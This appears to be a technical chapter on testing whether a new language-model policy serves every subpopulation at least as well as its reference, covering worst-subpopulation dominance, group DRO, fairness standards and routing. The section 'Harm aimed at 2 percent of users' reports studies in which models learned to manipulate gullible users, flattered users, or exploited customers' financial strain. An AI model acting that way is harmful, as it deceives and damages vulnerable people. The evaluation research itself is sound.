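A requirement between pooled and per-context dominance is that the new policy dominate the reference in every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the traffic. Nobody has to list these subpopulations in advance. A subpopulation can be any selection based on context, including a random subset of the people who share a context.

Selecting a share α of the traffic makes a context at most 1/α times as common as before. The requirement therefore covers every new mix whose weights w(x) are at most 1/α. At a given threshold t, the worst such mix consists of the contexts with the largest D(t|x), up to a total share of α. Dominance holds in every subpopulation of this size exactly when, at each threshold, the average of D(t|x) over the worst contexts at that threshold is at most zero. This average is a conditional value-at-risk, applied to the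 per-context gaps instead of the returns. The condition is pooled dominance when α = 1 and becomes per-context dominance as α approaches 0.

In the running example, when α is at least 0.1, the worst subpopulation contains the whole minority plus enough of the majority to reach the required size, so the minority makes up 0.1/α of it.

| α | Minority's share of the worst subpopulation | Average gap at 0 | Average gap at 1 |
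|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −0.070 | −0.080 |
| 0.5 | 20% | −0.040 | −0.060 |
| 0.3 | 33.3% | 0 | −0.033 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.050 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.200 | 0.100 |

The new policy passes for α of 0.3 or more. It would still pass if any context became up to 3.3 times as common, but the minority is too small for the requirement to protect it.

This result assumes that all majority prompts are alike. In the earlier variant, the new policy fails on 40 percent of the majority's long prompts and none of its short ones. The worst subpopulation then also includes long majority prompts, and the policy passes only when α is at least about 0.77. An evaluator who doesn't record prompt length would see no difference between the two cases, and would overstate how much change the policy can withstand.

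Jeong and Namkoong (2020), in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, developed this approach for average treatment effects. They prove that the worst average effect over any subpopulation making up at least a share α of the population equals the average over the worst share α of the per-context effects. They recommend reporting the α at which this average reaches zero, the smallest subpopulation size for which the overall finding still holds. In one of their examples, the per-context effects follow a normal distribution with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1, and negative effects are good. The treatment helps on average, but removing the tenth of people who gain most makes the average effect harmful.

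They also applied the method to Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 82,993 survey observations from 2009, enrolment was associated with a higher chance of a recent visit to a doctor. The average effect was significant at the 99 percent level, but the effect for the 80 percent of people with the smallest effects was not significant, a sign that the average might not hold if the population changed. Over the next decade, groups with larger effects, such as Hispanic people and recent immigrants, became a smaller share of the population, and the average effect lost its significance. Because people chose whether to enrol, the estimates are reliable only if the survey recorded everything that influenced both enrolment and visits. A non-significant effect is also not evidence of harm.

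The result was more robust in a second application, a survey experiment that asked some people whether the government spends too much on "welfare" and others whether it spends too much on "assistance to the poor". The wording effect was significant even in the worst-case 20 percent of the sample.

Smaller values of α require more data, because only responses from the worst-off contexts affect the result. Jeong and Namkoong use one part of the data to identify those contexts and another to correct the estimated effect, then swap the parts. This avoids using the same data both to find the contexts and to measure their losses.

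### Training for the worst group

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) trains a model to withstand changes of mix by minimising the largest expected loss over all mixes of a list of groups. Since the expected loss is linear in the groups' shares, the worst mix always consists of a single group, as *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) explains. Training therefore concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss.

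Group DRO differs from group dominance because it has no reference policy. Suppose the reference's mean return is 1.4 for one group and 0.6 for another, and a new policy's mean returns are 1.0 and 0.8. The new policy is better for the worst-off group but worse for the other. To aim at group dominance, training would have to minimise the largest value of F_new(t|g) − F_ref(t|g) over all groups and thresholds.

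Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on image and text classifiers that rely on misleading cues. In their Waterbirds dataset, for example, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, standard settings, worst group | Group DRO, stopped early, average | Group DRO, stopped early, worst group |
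|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (type of bird) | 97.3 | 60.0 | 76.9 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 94.8 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI (whether sentences agree) | 82.5 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, group DRO barely helped on two of the three datasets. The networks classified almost every training example correctly, even in the smallest groups, so no group had a high training loss for the method to reduce. They failed only on new examples. Stopping training early prevented this near-perfect fit and raised worst-group accuracy by 12 to 47 points compared with ordinary training, but lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4 points.

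Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, later matched the best methods with a simpler one, balancing the groups or classes in the training data. They found that group labels matter more for choosing among finished models than for training them. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports higher worst-group accuracy than group DRO with fewer group labels. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and found that existing methods help with only some kinds of shift.

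Small groups remain difficult. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026), which has only five training examples in one group of medical scans, notes that the training weights can collapse onto a single hard group, and adds a penalty that keeps them closer to equal. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that developers can't choose reliably between models when the validation data contain few minority examples. A lower training loss also may not improve accuracy. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), a standard version of the method reduced the average group loss but lowered two measures of accuracy by 2.1 and 1.4 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Training for the worst group may make group dominance more likely, but an evaluator still has to test for it on new data.

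### Choosing a family of weights

The requirements discussed so far differ only in which weights w(x) they allow in the inequality Σ w(x) P(x) D(t|x) ≤ 0:

- Pooled dominance allows only w(x) = 1.
- Group dominance allows weights that are constant within each group.
- Dominance in every subpopulation of share α allows all weights up to 1/α.
- Per-context dominance allows all nonnegative weights.

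A developer can choose any other family between the first and the last. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) does this for prediction sets. A set has the right coverage in every context exactly when its coverage error averages to zero under every weighting function. No method can guarantee this from a finite sample without assumptions, so the paper's method requires it only for a chosen class of functions. If the class consists of combinations of finitely many functions, the method gives an exact guarantee for every shift in the class, whatever the data distribution. For richer classes, it estimates the coverage to expect under a given shift.

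The same idea makes dominance testable. If every weight in the family is a nonnegative combination of k basic weights, an evaluator only needs to compare the policy with its reference under those k weights at each threshold. The evaluator can then require the policy to pass all k comparisons, using the methods for a finite list of groups. Unlike groups, the weights can overlap and vary smoothly.

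For example, let x be a prompt's length, scaled to be uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, and suppose D(t|x) = −0.3 + 0.4x at every threshold below the highest return. The new policy gains on shorter prompts but loses on the longest quarter. The average gap is −0.10. It is −0.033 with the weight 2x, which favours long prompts, and −0.167 with 2(1 − x), which favours short ones. The policy therefore dominates under every mix in which the frequency of prompts rises or falls linearly with length. It does not dominate if only the longest quarter remains, because the average gap there is +0.05.

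Economists call such weights *instrument functions*. *Inference Based on Conditional Moment Inequalities* (Andrews and Shi, 2013) shows how to choose an infinite collection of them that loses no information. The method rescales each characteristic to run from 0 to 1, then divides its range into 2 equal parts, then 4, then 6, and so on. Each weight counts only the contexts inside one of the resulting cubes. In the prompt-length example, dividing the range in two gives a gap of 0 for the longer half, and dividing it in four reveals the loss in the longest quarter. Any failure that affects a positive share of contexts appears in some cube, even if the return distributions jump from one context to the next. A fixed finite collection can miss a failure, as the linear weights did. Delgado and Escanciano's running total over age uses the same principle, with age ranges instead of cubes.

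*Inference based on many conditional moment inequalities* (Andrews and Shi, 2017) extends the method to conditional stochastic dominance by checking every cube at every threshold. The data contain both outcomes for each context, as when two policies answer the same prompt. With enough data, the test detects any fixed failure that affects a positive share of contexts. But its null hypothesis is dominance, and when contexts have many characteristics, most cubes contain no test prompts, so a policy that passes may still do worse than its reference in some cubes.

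A small family avoids this problem if it includes the shifts that occur. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that the right family is typically unknown. The paper had to use general-purpose smooth weights to apply Gibbs and colleagues' method to two image benchmarks, because the shifts were hard to describe.

### Changes that reweighting does not cover

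Reweighting can change how common a known context is, but it cannot introduce one that had probability zero. Suppose a new policy gives useless answers 20 percent of the time in every language it now serves, while the reference does so 30 percent of the time. A language is then added in which the new policy's answers are all useless and the reference's are still useless 30 percent of the time. The new policy stops dominating in the pooled comparison once the new language exceeds 12.5 percent of traffic, although it had dominated in every earlier context. Whether a gain extends to unfamiliar contexts depends on how the trained model generalises, so an evaluator has to test it directly, as Chittepu and colleagues did for RAD with HarmBench.

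Group dominance also doesn't protect against changes in the mix of prompts inside a group. In the variant with short and long prompts, the new policy dominates in the majority group as long as at most 75 percent of that group's prompts are long. Above that, the reference dominates there, even if each group's share of traffic stays the same. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, make this criticism of group DRO in language model training and add protection against changes in the prompts within each group, up to a size the developer sets. Their theoretical bound on the training error shrinks with the fourth root of the smallest group's sample size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many examples from that group.

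Jian and Yang also protect against changes in people's preferences between the same two responses to the same prompt. Such a change can undo even per-context dominance. Suppose people ask an assistant for a tax rate. The reference always tells them to look it up on the government's website, which earns a reward of 1. The new policy always states the same rate, which is correct and earns 2. When the government changes the rate, both policies give the same answers as before, but the new policy's answer is now wrong and earns 0, so the reference dominates on this prompt. If the evaluator counts the date as part of the context, every prompt sent after the change is a new context that the evaluation didn't include.

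Per-context dominance still holds when the returns change but keep their order on each prompt, even if the changes differ from prompt to prompt. For example, an excellent answer may become less valuable but remain better than an adequate one.

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) lets the weights depend on the outcome as well as the context, so its guarantee for prediction sets also covers some changes in outcomes within a context. An equivalent for policies would not help in the tax example, because a return of 0 never occurred on that prompt before the change. In medicine, *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026) calls a change in outcomes for the same kind of patient a "mechanism shift" and distinguishes it from a change in the mix of patients, which reweighting can partly correct. After a mechanism shift, it recommends retraining or a formal analysis of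 whether the findings still apply. If retraining is not feasible, it advises using the treatment rule only for kinds of patients with strong evidence from the trial.

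## Fairness between groups of users

Even if the mix of users never changes, a developer still has to decide whose losses are acceptable. Pooled dominance does not address this question because it treats users as interchangeable, while group dominance rules out any policy that makes any group worse off.

### Ignoring who gets what

Suppose an assistant has only two users, and a new policy changes their returns from (1, 3) to (4, 1). Sorted from lowest to highest, the returns change from (1, 3) to (1, 4), so the new policy dominates the old one overall, even though the second user loses two points.

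Economists compare income distributions in the same way. Saposnik (1981), in *Rank-dominance in income distributions*, says one distribution *rank-dominates* another if the income at every position, from the poorest upwards, is at least as high. He proves that this holds exactly when the first distribution is at least as good under every measure of social welfare that rises with people's incomes and is *anonymous*, meaning that it ignores who receives which income. Pooled dominance over users is rank dominance with returns in place of incomes.

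Saposnik connects the idea to John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, behind which people choose principles for a society without knowing their own position in it. Someone who expects to land in the lowest position will want that position to be as good as possible, but someone who thinks every position equally likely will accept any change that improves the distribution rank by rank, including the change from (1, 3) to (4, 1). A *Pareto improvement*, which leaves nobody worse off, always produces a rank-dominating distribution. The converse is false, since the change from (1, 3) to (4, 1) leaves the second person worse off.

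*On evaluating income distributions* (Saposnik, 1983) shows that rank dominance is equivalent to the *Suppes-Sen grading principle*. Under that principle, one distribution is at least as just as another if their people can be paired so that each person in the first is at least as well off as their counterpart in the second. In the example, the first user's new return of 4 is paired with the second user's old return of 3, and the second user's new return of 1 with the first user's old return of 1. The second user can fairly object that the return of 4 goes to someone else, while their own return falls from 3 to 1.

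The 1983 paper also finds that anonymity need not harm anyone when the set of attainable distributions is symmetric, a condition it calls "equal opportunity". If (4, 1) is attainable, symmetry means that (1, 4) is too, and moving there from (1, 3) harms nobody. A developer in that position would never have to accept individual losses to get pooled gains. With language models the symmetry usually fails. It may be easy to train a policy that serves speakers of a common language better, but there may be too little text to train one that gives the same gain to speakers of a rare language instead.

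### Three premises and their critics

The case for group dominance rests on three premises:

1. Each group has its own claim on how well the system serves it.
2. A gain to one group does not compensate another group for a loss.
3. What the reference policy gives each group is a fair starting point for counting gains and losses.

If all three are true, a developer should not replace the reference unless the new policy dominates it in every group.

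Critics of the first premise can reply that only individuals have claims, and that a group is just a way of sorting them. They can add that group dominance does not constrain how returns are distributed within each group, as the earlier example of the majority's long prompts showed. Defenders can restate the premise in terms of individuals. Nobody can estimate a separate return distribution for someone who has sent five prompts, so that person's group is often the best available evidence about how the system will treat them. This answers the objection, but it commits defenders to using finer groups whenever the data allow.

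The second premise is the most contested. In the running example, out of every 1,000 prompts, the majority gets 90 fewer useless answers and the minority gets 20 more. Refusing the new policy for the minority's sake denies the majority a much larger benefit, and most public decisions, such as where to build a road, impose losses on some people for larger gains to others. One defence of such trade-offs is that gains and losses even out across groups over time. Suppose ten updates each raise the mean return of nine groups by 0.1 and lower that of a tenth group by 0.3. Every group ends up 0.6 ahead if a different group loses each time, but if the same group always loses, it ends up 3.0 behind while the others gain 1.0.

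So the defence depends on whether losses fall on different groups from one system to the next. There is reason to doubt this, because groups with little training data are likely to be at a disadvantage in one system after another, as with the accents in Metzger and colleagues' speech recognition tests. The premise is also stronger when the developer could avoid the loss, for example by keeping the old policy for the group that loses.

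The third premise fails if the reference already favours some users without good reason, and there is plenty of evidence that language models do. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real Chinese prompts for writing tasks, had a model translate them into English at controlled levels of fluency, and gave the same 5,000 variants to 34 open-weight models. They scored each prompt from 1 to 4 on dimensions such as content, vocabulary and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). Each extra point on a dimension was associated with a response scoring 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale, while a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. The quality scores came from a language model whose ratings correlated only moderately with human annotators' (0.55), so the size of the effect is uncertain.

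*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) attached short biographies to multiple-choice questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B all answered less accurately when the biography described someone with weaker English, with less education or from outside the United States, according to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026).

If such a model is the reference, group dominance protects the advantage of the users it already serves best. Suppose an assistant can pass 100 hard requests a day to human experts, and 98 of those it passes on come from the majority and 2 from the minority, although the minority makes a tenth of the hard requests. Moving eight places to the minority would be fairer, but group dominance rules it out because some majority users would get worse answers. Defenders can reply that most improvements don't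 involve this trade-off, since a model can usually learn a dialect without getting worse at the standard language. Where resources are fixed, they can choose a different reference, such as the same model with its 100 places allocated by need. But fairness then depends mostly on the choice of reference, which group dominance does not settle.

### Parity and the worst-off group

Two other standards of fairness don't use a reference. *Parity* requires that all groups do equally well. *Maximin* chooses the policy under which the worst-off group does best, which is also the aim of group DRO. The following table compares four candidate policies with a reference that already serves the groups unequally. Each answer is either useful or not, so a higher share of useful answers is equivalent to dominance. The minority again sends 10 percent of prompts.

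| | Majority, useful (%) | Minority, useful (%) | Overall (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 80 | 60 | 78.0 | 20 |
| Unequal gains | 90 | 65 | 87.5 | 25 |
| Majority first | 85 | 50 | 81.5 | 35 |
| Levelling down | 60 | 60 | 60.0 | 0 |
| Minority first | 75 | 70 | 74.5 | 5 |

Pooled dominance accepts "unequal gains" and "majority first". Group dominance accepts only "unequal gains", which benefits both groups but widens the gap between them from 20 to 25 points. Parity selects "levelling down", which helps nobody and leaves the majority 20 points worse off. Maximin selects "minority first", because its worst-off group reaches 70, higher than the worst-off group under any other policy. Out of 1,000 prompts, "minority first" gives the minority 10 more useful answers than the reference does and the majority 45 fewer.

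People who care about equality would rarely choose "levelling down" when better policies are available. They might still object to "unequal gains", for instance if the two groups compete for the same jobs and the better-served group gets further ahead. Group dominance allows the gap to grow with every update, as long as no update makes the minority worse off.

How much a decision-maker gives up to meet each standard depends on the application. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) compared parity and maximin for lending decisions, using a German credit dataset. It measured the lender's benefit as expected profit and used a different measure for applicants. Rules with a separate approval threshold for each group could satisfy maximin while keeping about 98 percent of the lender's best possible expected profit. Removing the gap between groups entirely left the lender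 with less than 75 percent. Partly random decisions balanced profit and parity better than fixed thresholds did.

Parity and maximin, unlike group dominance, require a return of 1 to mean the same thing in every group. If a reward model deducted 0.2 from every answer written in a certain dialect, the measured gap between groups would change, but the comparison of two policies within the dialect would not.

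A reward model that ranks answers wrongly is a more serious problem, and it leads to wrong conclusions under all three standards. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) lists cases in which a reward model's ranking of two responses reversed when the text was in African American Language. Haq and Saldías report an average accuracy loss of 4 percent.

### Checking the neediest group first

People who disagree about how much more a minority's gains should count may still agree about which group needs help most. Atkinson and Bourguignon (1987), in *Income Distribution and Differences in Needs*, built a test on that kind of agreement. Lambert and Ramos, in *Welfare Comparisons*, present a general version of it. Number the groups from 1, the neediest, to n. *Sequential dominance* then requires, for every j from 1 to n and every threshold t,

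Σ P(i) [F_new(t|i) − F_ref(t|i)] ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over groups 1 to j. In words, the new policy has to dominate in the neediest group, then in the two neediest groups merged, and so on until the last step, which is pooled dominance. Group dominance therefore implies sequential dominance, which implies pooled dominance.

The test matches a specific class of preferences. Let U_i(t) be the value of a return t to a member of group i, and suppose that an extra unit of return is always worth something and is worth at least as much in a needier group. The change in total welfare is

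Σ P(i) ∫ U_i′(t) [F_ref(t|i) − F_new(t|i)] dt.

Let D_j = U_j′ − U_{j+1}′ be the extra weight that group j gets over the next group, with D_n = U_n′. Then U_i′ = D_i + D_{i+1} + … + D_n, and regrouping the terms gives

Σ ∫ D_j(t) { Σ P(i) [F_ref(t|i) − F_new(t|i)] } dt,

where the outer sum runs over all j and the inner one over groups 1 to j. Each D_j is nonnegative by assumption, and each inner sum is nonnegative when sequential dominance holds, so welfare cannot fall. Nobody has to say how much more the needier group counts.

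In the running example, if the minority is the needier group, the new policy fails sequential dominance at the first step. A different policy gives the minority returns of 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60, and the majority 0.32, 0.40 and 0.28. The majority does slightly worse than under the reference (0.30, 0.40, 0.30), so group dominance fails. The minority does much better, and in the pool the chance of a useless answer falls from 0.300 to 0.293 and the chance of scoring at most 1 falls from 0.700 to 0.688. This policy satisfies sequential dominance, under which a less needy group can lose if needier groups gain enough at the same threshold, but gains to a less needy group can't make up for a needier group's loss.

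The requirement can still be too strict. Lambert and Ramos give an example with three couples, with incomes of 4, 6 and 8, and three single people with incomes of 6 each. A reform takes 1 from each single person and gives 2 to each couple, with the difference coming from outside. They believe most analysts would approve. But the reform fails at the last step, because it raises the number of households with an income of 5 or less from one to three. They propose a weaker test, which adds assumptions about how the value of extra income declines, and the reform passes it.

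Another criticism of the approach, which Ooghe (2004) calls the main one in *Bounded Sequential Dominance Criteria*, is that it ranks groups by need at every level of income. Its assumptions allow a couple with ten times a single person's income to have higher priority, so the test cannot approve a transfer from the couple to the single person. Likewise, a user from a needy group who already gets excellent answers could take priority over a badly served user from another group.

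Ooghe tried to set both an upper and a lower limit on this priority. Under the full set of assumptions, the two limits together leave a criterion that depends only on average income, but either limit alone gives a usable test.

Ooghe also describes an extension for populations whose composition changes, which counts a larger share of needy households as a loss. This makes sense for a country's households but not for an assistant's users, because a larger share of needy users may mean that the assistant has become useful to them.

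### Harm aimed at 2 percent of users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows how training can leave a small group worse off without anyone intending it. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained open-weight model, on feedback from simulated users. In the therapy setting, users described problems such as gambling, drinking or violent impulses.

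1. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote tens of thousands of opening situations. Each included notes on the user's background.
2. For most users, the notes implied that the person was independent. For the rest, they implied that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.
3. The model in training replied, and a second copy of Llama rated the reply from 1 to 10 as that user might. Gullible users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged their harmful plans.
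4. The top sixteenth of conversations served as thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. Training on these gave a new model, and the cycle began again.

When only 2 percent of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to reply appropriately to the rest. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gullible users shrank. When the share was 10 percent, the model told a recovering methamphetamine user who was struggling to stay awake at work to take a small dose of the drug.

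Standard benchmarks did not detect the change when 2 percent of users were gullible. The trained model's scores for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity did not differ from the original model's. Mixing ordinary safety data into training did little to prevent the behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the total. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped but did not solve the problem.

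The pooled rate of harm could easily hide such a loss. Suppose that the reference gives harmful replies to 3 percent of all users, and that the new policy does so for 0.5 percent of ordinary users and 90 percent of gullible ones. The overall rate falls from 3 to about 2.3 percent. A group comparison would reveal the loss only if the return reflected users' interests. Gullible users liked the harmful replies, so a developer who used their ratings as the return could find that the new policy dominated in both groups.

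The simulated users may be more extreme than real ones, but some of the same conditions appear in real use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. In separate data from users who gave feedback, conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. These data are observational, so they don't show that the model targeted anyone.

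OpenAI had a related failure in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Aggregate results from tests on a small share of users looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway and began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's account gives no results by type of user, so it is evidence that aggregate approval ratings can mislead, but not evidence about whether the model targeted particular users.

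Whether training harms a small group or everybody seems to depend on what the model can see. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a Qwen model on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers judge whether the poster was at fault in a dispute.

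When the model had no information about what users wanted, it became more lenient with all of them. The original model told 34 percent of at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong, and each extra 10 percentage points of validation-seeking users in training raised this share by 3 to 4 points. Asking for honesty made little difference, as the share rose by 11 points among at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong and by 13 among those who made no request. The model still distinguished posters who were at fault from those who were not as well as before, but it sided with both groups more often.

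When users' wishes were stated during training, the model mostly targeted its support at those who sought validation. It sided with at least 96 percent of them, whether or not they were at fault. Among the other users, it sided with fewer of those at fault than the original model did.

Williams and colleagues found an intermediate result when gullible and other users opened with identical messages and differed only in the rest of the conversation. With equal numbers of each, the model behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gullible users and 20 percent of those with other users.

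A company can also cause targeting by instructing a model, without training it. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, asked 15 models to advise customers in 540 everyday situations, then told each model to promote the option it had not recommended. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Without instructions, the assistant always recommended the refund. When told to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's tight budget as a reason to accept the voucher.

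Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the company's option, and 12 used customers' distress or financial strain to do so. Among the nine open-weight models, mentioning financial strain raised the rate of such exploitation by 10.4 percentage points compared with saying that money was no problem. Mentioning distress raised it by 6.7 points. Customers who admitted knowing little were exploited 3.4 points less often than those who claimed knowledge, so guesses about which groups are at risk can be wrong.

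### Which groups count

A developer who promises that no group will be worse off has to say which groups are covered. Checking a few attributes separately is not enough, because a loss can be confined to the overlap between groups, as in the earlier example with two languages and two topics. Michael Kearns and colleagues called this kind of problem "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018. They proposed protecting every group that a chosen family of simple rules can pick out, and showed that finding a group that loses is, in the worst case, as hard as a standard machine learning problem known to be difficult.

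Such families grow quickly. With ten yes-or-no attributes, a rule can require, exclude or ignore each one, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 overlapping groups. The main obstacle to testing them all is that many contain very few people.

Language and dialect are obvious candidates for the list, because every prompt is written in some language and dialect. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term *quality-of-service harms* for differences in how useful a model is to different social groups, and traces many of them to data that over-represent native English speakers from wealthy Western countries. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports higher error rates in Swahili and Burmese, and much lower accuracy on questions about Ethiopian culture in Amharic than on questions about the United States.

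Differences within one language can also be large. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) rewrote multiple-choice questions in several varieties of English. Among questions that a model got right in standard American English, accuracy fell by 5 to 16 percentage points on one benchmark and by 7 to 20 on another, with Singaporean and African American English affected most. These figures overstate the net effect because they leave out questions that the model got wrong in standard American English but right in another variety. Average accuracy on the full set of questions also fell.

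*Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (2025) found that only proprietary models understood a regional dialect well. Speakers of that dialect therefore have to pay for one of these models and send it their data, or write in the prestige dialect.

These studies compare groups under the same model, so they are evidence of disparities. They don't show whether a new model leaves any group worse off than the old one did, which would require testing both models on the same dialects.

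The way an evaluator assigns people to a group can reverse the result. Haq and Saldías collected over 24,000 responses from two open-weight models to prompts on gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts the user said "I'm Black" in standard English, and in others the user wrote the instruction in African American Vernacular English without stating an identity. The stated identity made the models refuse more often and moved their answers further from the reference text. The dialect cut refusals to almost zero and brought the answers slightly closer to the reference than standard English did. However, it also made the answers more negative, especially on politics and religion.

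An evaluator who grouped users by what they say about themselves would conclude that the models serve Black users worse, but one who grouped them by dialect might conclude the opposite. The result also depends on whether a blunt answer is better than a refusal, which an evaluator who uses a single score for the return has to decide in advance. The dialect prompts were artificial, with only a sentence of instruction rewritten, so the study shows how models react to cues, not how they treat real speakers.

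Often the evaluator does not know who belongs to a group and must rely on a proxy. In the running example, suppose that software infers users' first language from their writing, and that it flags 80 percent of the minority and 5 percent of the majority. The minority then makes up 64 percent of the flagged users, and the share of useless answers in the flagged group rises from 30 to 39 percent, which is less than half the real increase for the minority. If the software instead flags 60 percent of the minority and 15 percent of the majority, the minority makes up only 31 percent of the flagged users. This is below the break-even share of one third, so the new policy dominates in the flagged group and the evaluator sees no loss.

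The law may prevent a developer from collecting better data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, prohibits processing data on ethnic origin or health unless one of its listed exceptions applies. Developers can avoid part of the problem by testing on prompts they write themselves. Jiang and colleagues needed no customer records because they wrote pairs of messages that differed in one sentence, such as one about whether money was tight. Tests like these show how a model responds to a signal, but not how common the signal is or what else distinguishes the people who send it.

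Rules may also forbid a policy to act on an attribute, which is different from using the attribute in evaluation. Such a rule can increase the loss required to equalize results. In Gupta and colleagues' lending example, policies that ignored the applicant's group could not nearly close the gap without a large loss to the lender, while policies with separate thresholds could. Removing an attribute from the input also doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because other inputs can act as substitutes for it.

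In one of Williams and colleagues' variants, the notes about gullible users differed from the others only in mentioning red things, such as a lucky red armband, instead of blue ones. The model learned to target people who liked red, and learned this faster than when the notes described users as gullible. A list of protected attributes would not have included favourite colour, so an evaluator would have had to search the model's replies for groups that nobody had named.

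## The performance given up, and rules between the two extremes

Protecting every group can deprive some groups of a gain. How much they lose depends mostly on whether the system can tell the groups apart before it responds.

### When routing makes protection free

Suppose that software in the running example recognises the minority's language. *Routing* then sends the minority's prompts to the reference and all other prompts to the new policy. The majority gets a mean return of 1.2 and the minority keeps its 1.0, so the overall mean is 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 1.18. Using the new policy for everyone gives 1.15, and keeping the reference gives 1.00. Requiring group dominance sacrifices no performance here, because it rules out only uses of the new policy that lower the mean.

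Finer routing can raise the mean further. In the variant where the new policy does better on the majority's short prompts but worse on the majority's long prompts, sending those long prompts to the reference as well raises the mean to 1.27.

If the software cannot tell the groups apart, it can only choose what share of all traffic the new policy answers. Sending a share λ to the new policy raises the minority's chance of a useless answer by 0.2λ, so group dominance rules out any use of the new policy. The developer then gives up the whole gain of 0.15.

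Many real cases lie between these two. The language detector in the fairness example flags 80 percent of the minority and 5 percent of the majority. If flagged prompts go to the reference, the overall mean is 1.165, but a fifth of the minority still gets the new policy. The minority's chance of a useless answer therefore rises from 0.30 to 0.34, and group dominance fails.

*Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) studies a similar limit. Its router decides, before running an expensive model, whether a cheaper and more interpretable one is safe for a given input. The router could avoid the expensive model on two thirds of inputs under a loose tolerance, but under a strict one only 16 percent of inputs were safe, and routing failed. The paper attributes such failures to the problem rather than the router, since the input features limit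 how well any router can do. The guarantee limits the average rate of violations, not the rate in each region of inputs, so a certified router may still fail often on one group.

### Where the conflict comes from

The overall mean return is Σ P(x) m(x), where m(x) is the mean return in context x. A policy that can choose its response to each context separately maximises this sum by maximising every m(x). If the reference's responses are among its options, no context has a lower mean than under the reference. Leqi and Kennedy (2021) make this point about medical treatment in *Median Optimal Treatment Regimes*. The rule with the best average outcome treats exactly those patients whose expected outcome is better with treatment. Leqi and Kennedy regard the value for each type of patient as more fundamental than the population mean, which summarises it in one number.

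When a response can only succeed or fail, a higher mean is equivalent to dominance, so a policy that maximises expected reward without constraints also dominates the reference in every context, though it may not when there are more than two possible returns. In the medical example, requiring dominance rules out policy A in favour of policy B and lowers mean return by 0.1, even with a single context.

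A conflict between groups arises when the policy cannot choose separately for each context, for example because contexts share parameters. Suppose a model has one setting s between 0 and 1, the majority's loss is (1 − s)² and the minority's is s². The reference uses s = 0.5, so each group's loss is 0.25. If 90 percent of prompts come from the majority, s = 0.9 gives the lowest average loss, but it cuts the majority's loss to 0.01 and raises the minority's to 0.81. Any move from 0.5 hurts one of the groups, so no change satisfies group dominance, even though the average loss could fall from 0.25 to 0.09.

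When some settings do help everyone, the choice of objective determines whether training finds them. Minimising the worst group's *regret* may harm a group with little to gain. A group's regret is the gap between its result and the best result it could have had. Suppose group 1 can gain at most 1 over the baseline and group 2 at most 10. One shared predictor gives gains of −2 and 7, so both regrets are 3. Another gives gains of 0.5 and 5, so the regrets are 0.5 and 5. The regret rule picks the first predictor, which leaves group 1 worse off than the baseline. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) instead divides each group's gain by the most that group could gain and maximises the smallest ratio, which picks the second predictor. If the baseline is one of the available predictors, this rule never harms a group, because keeping the baseline gives every group a ratio of zero.

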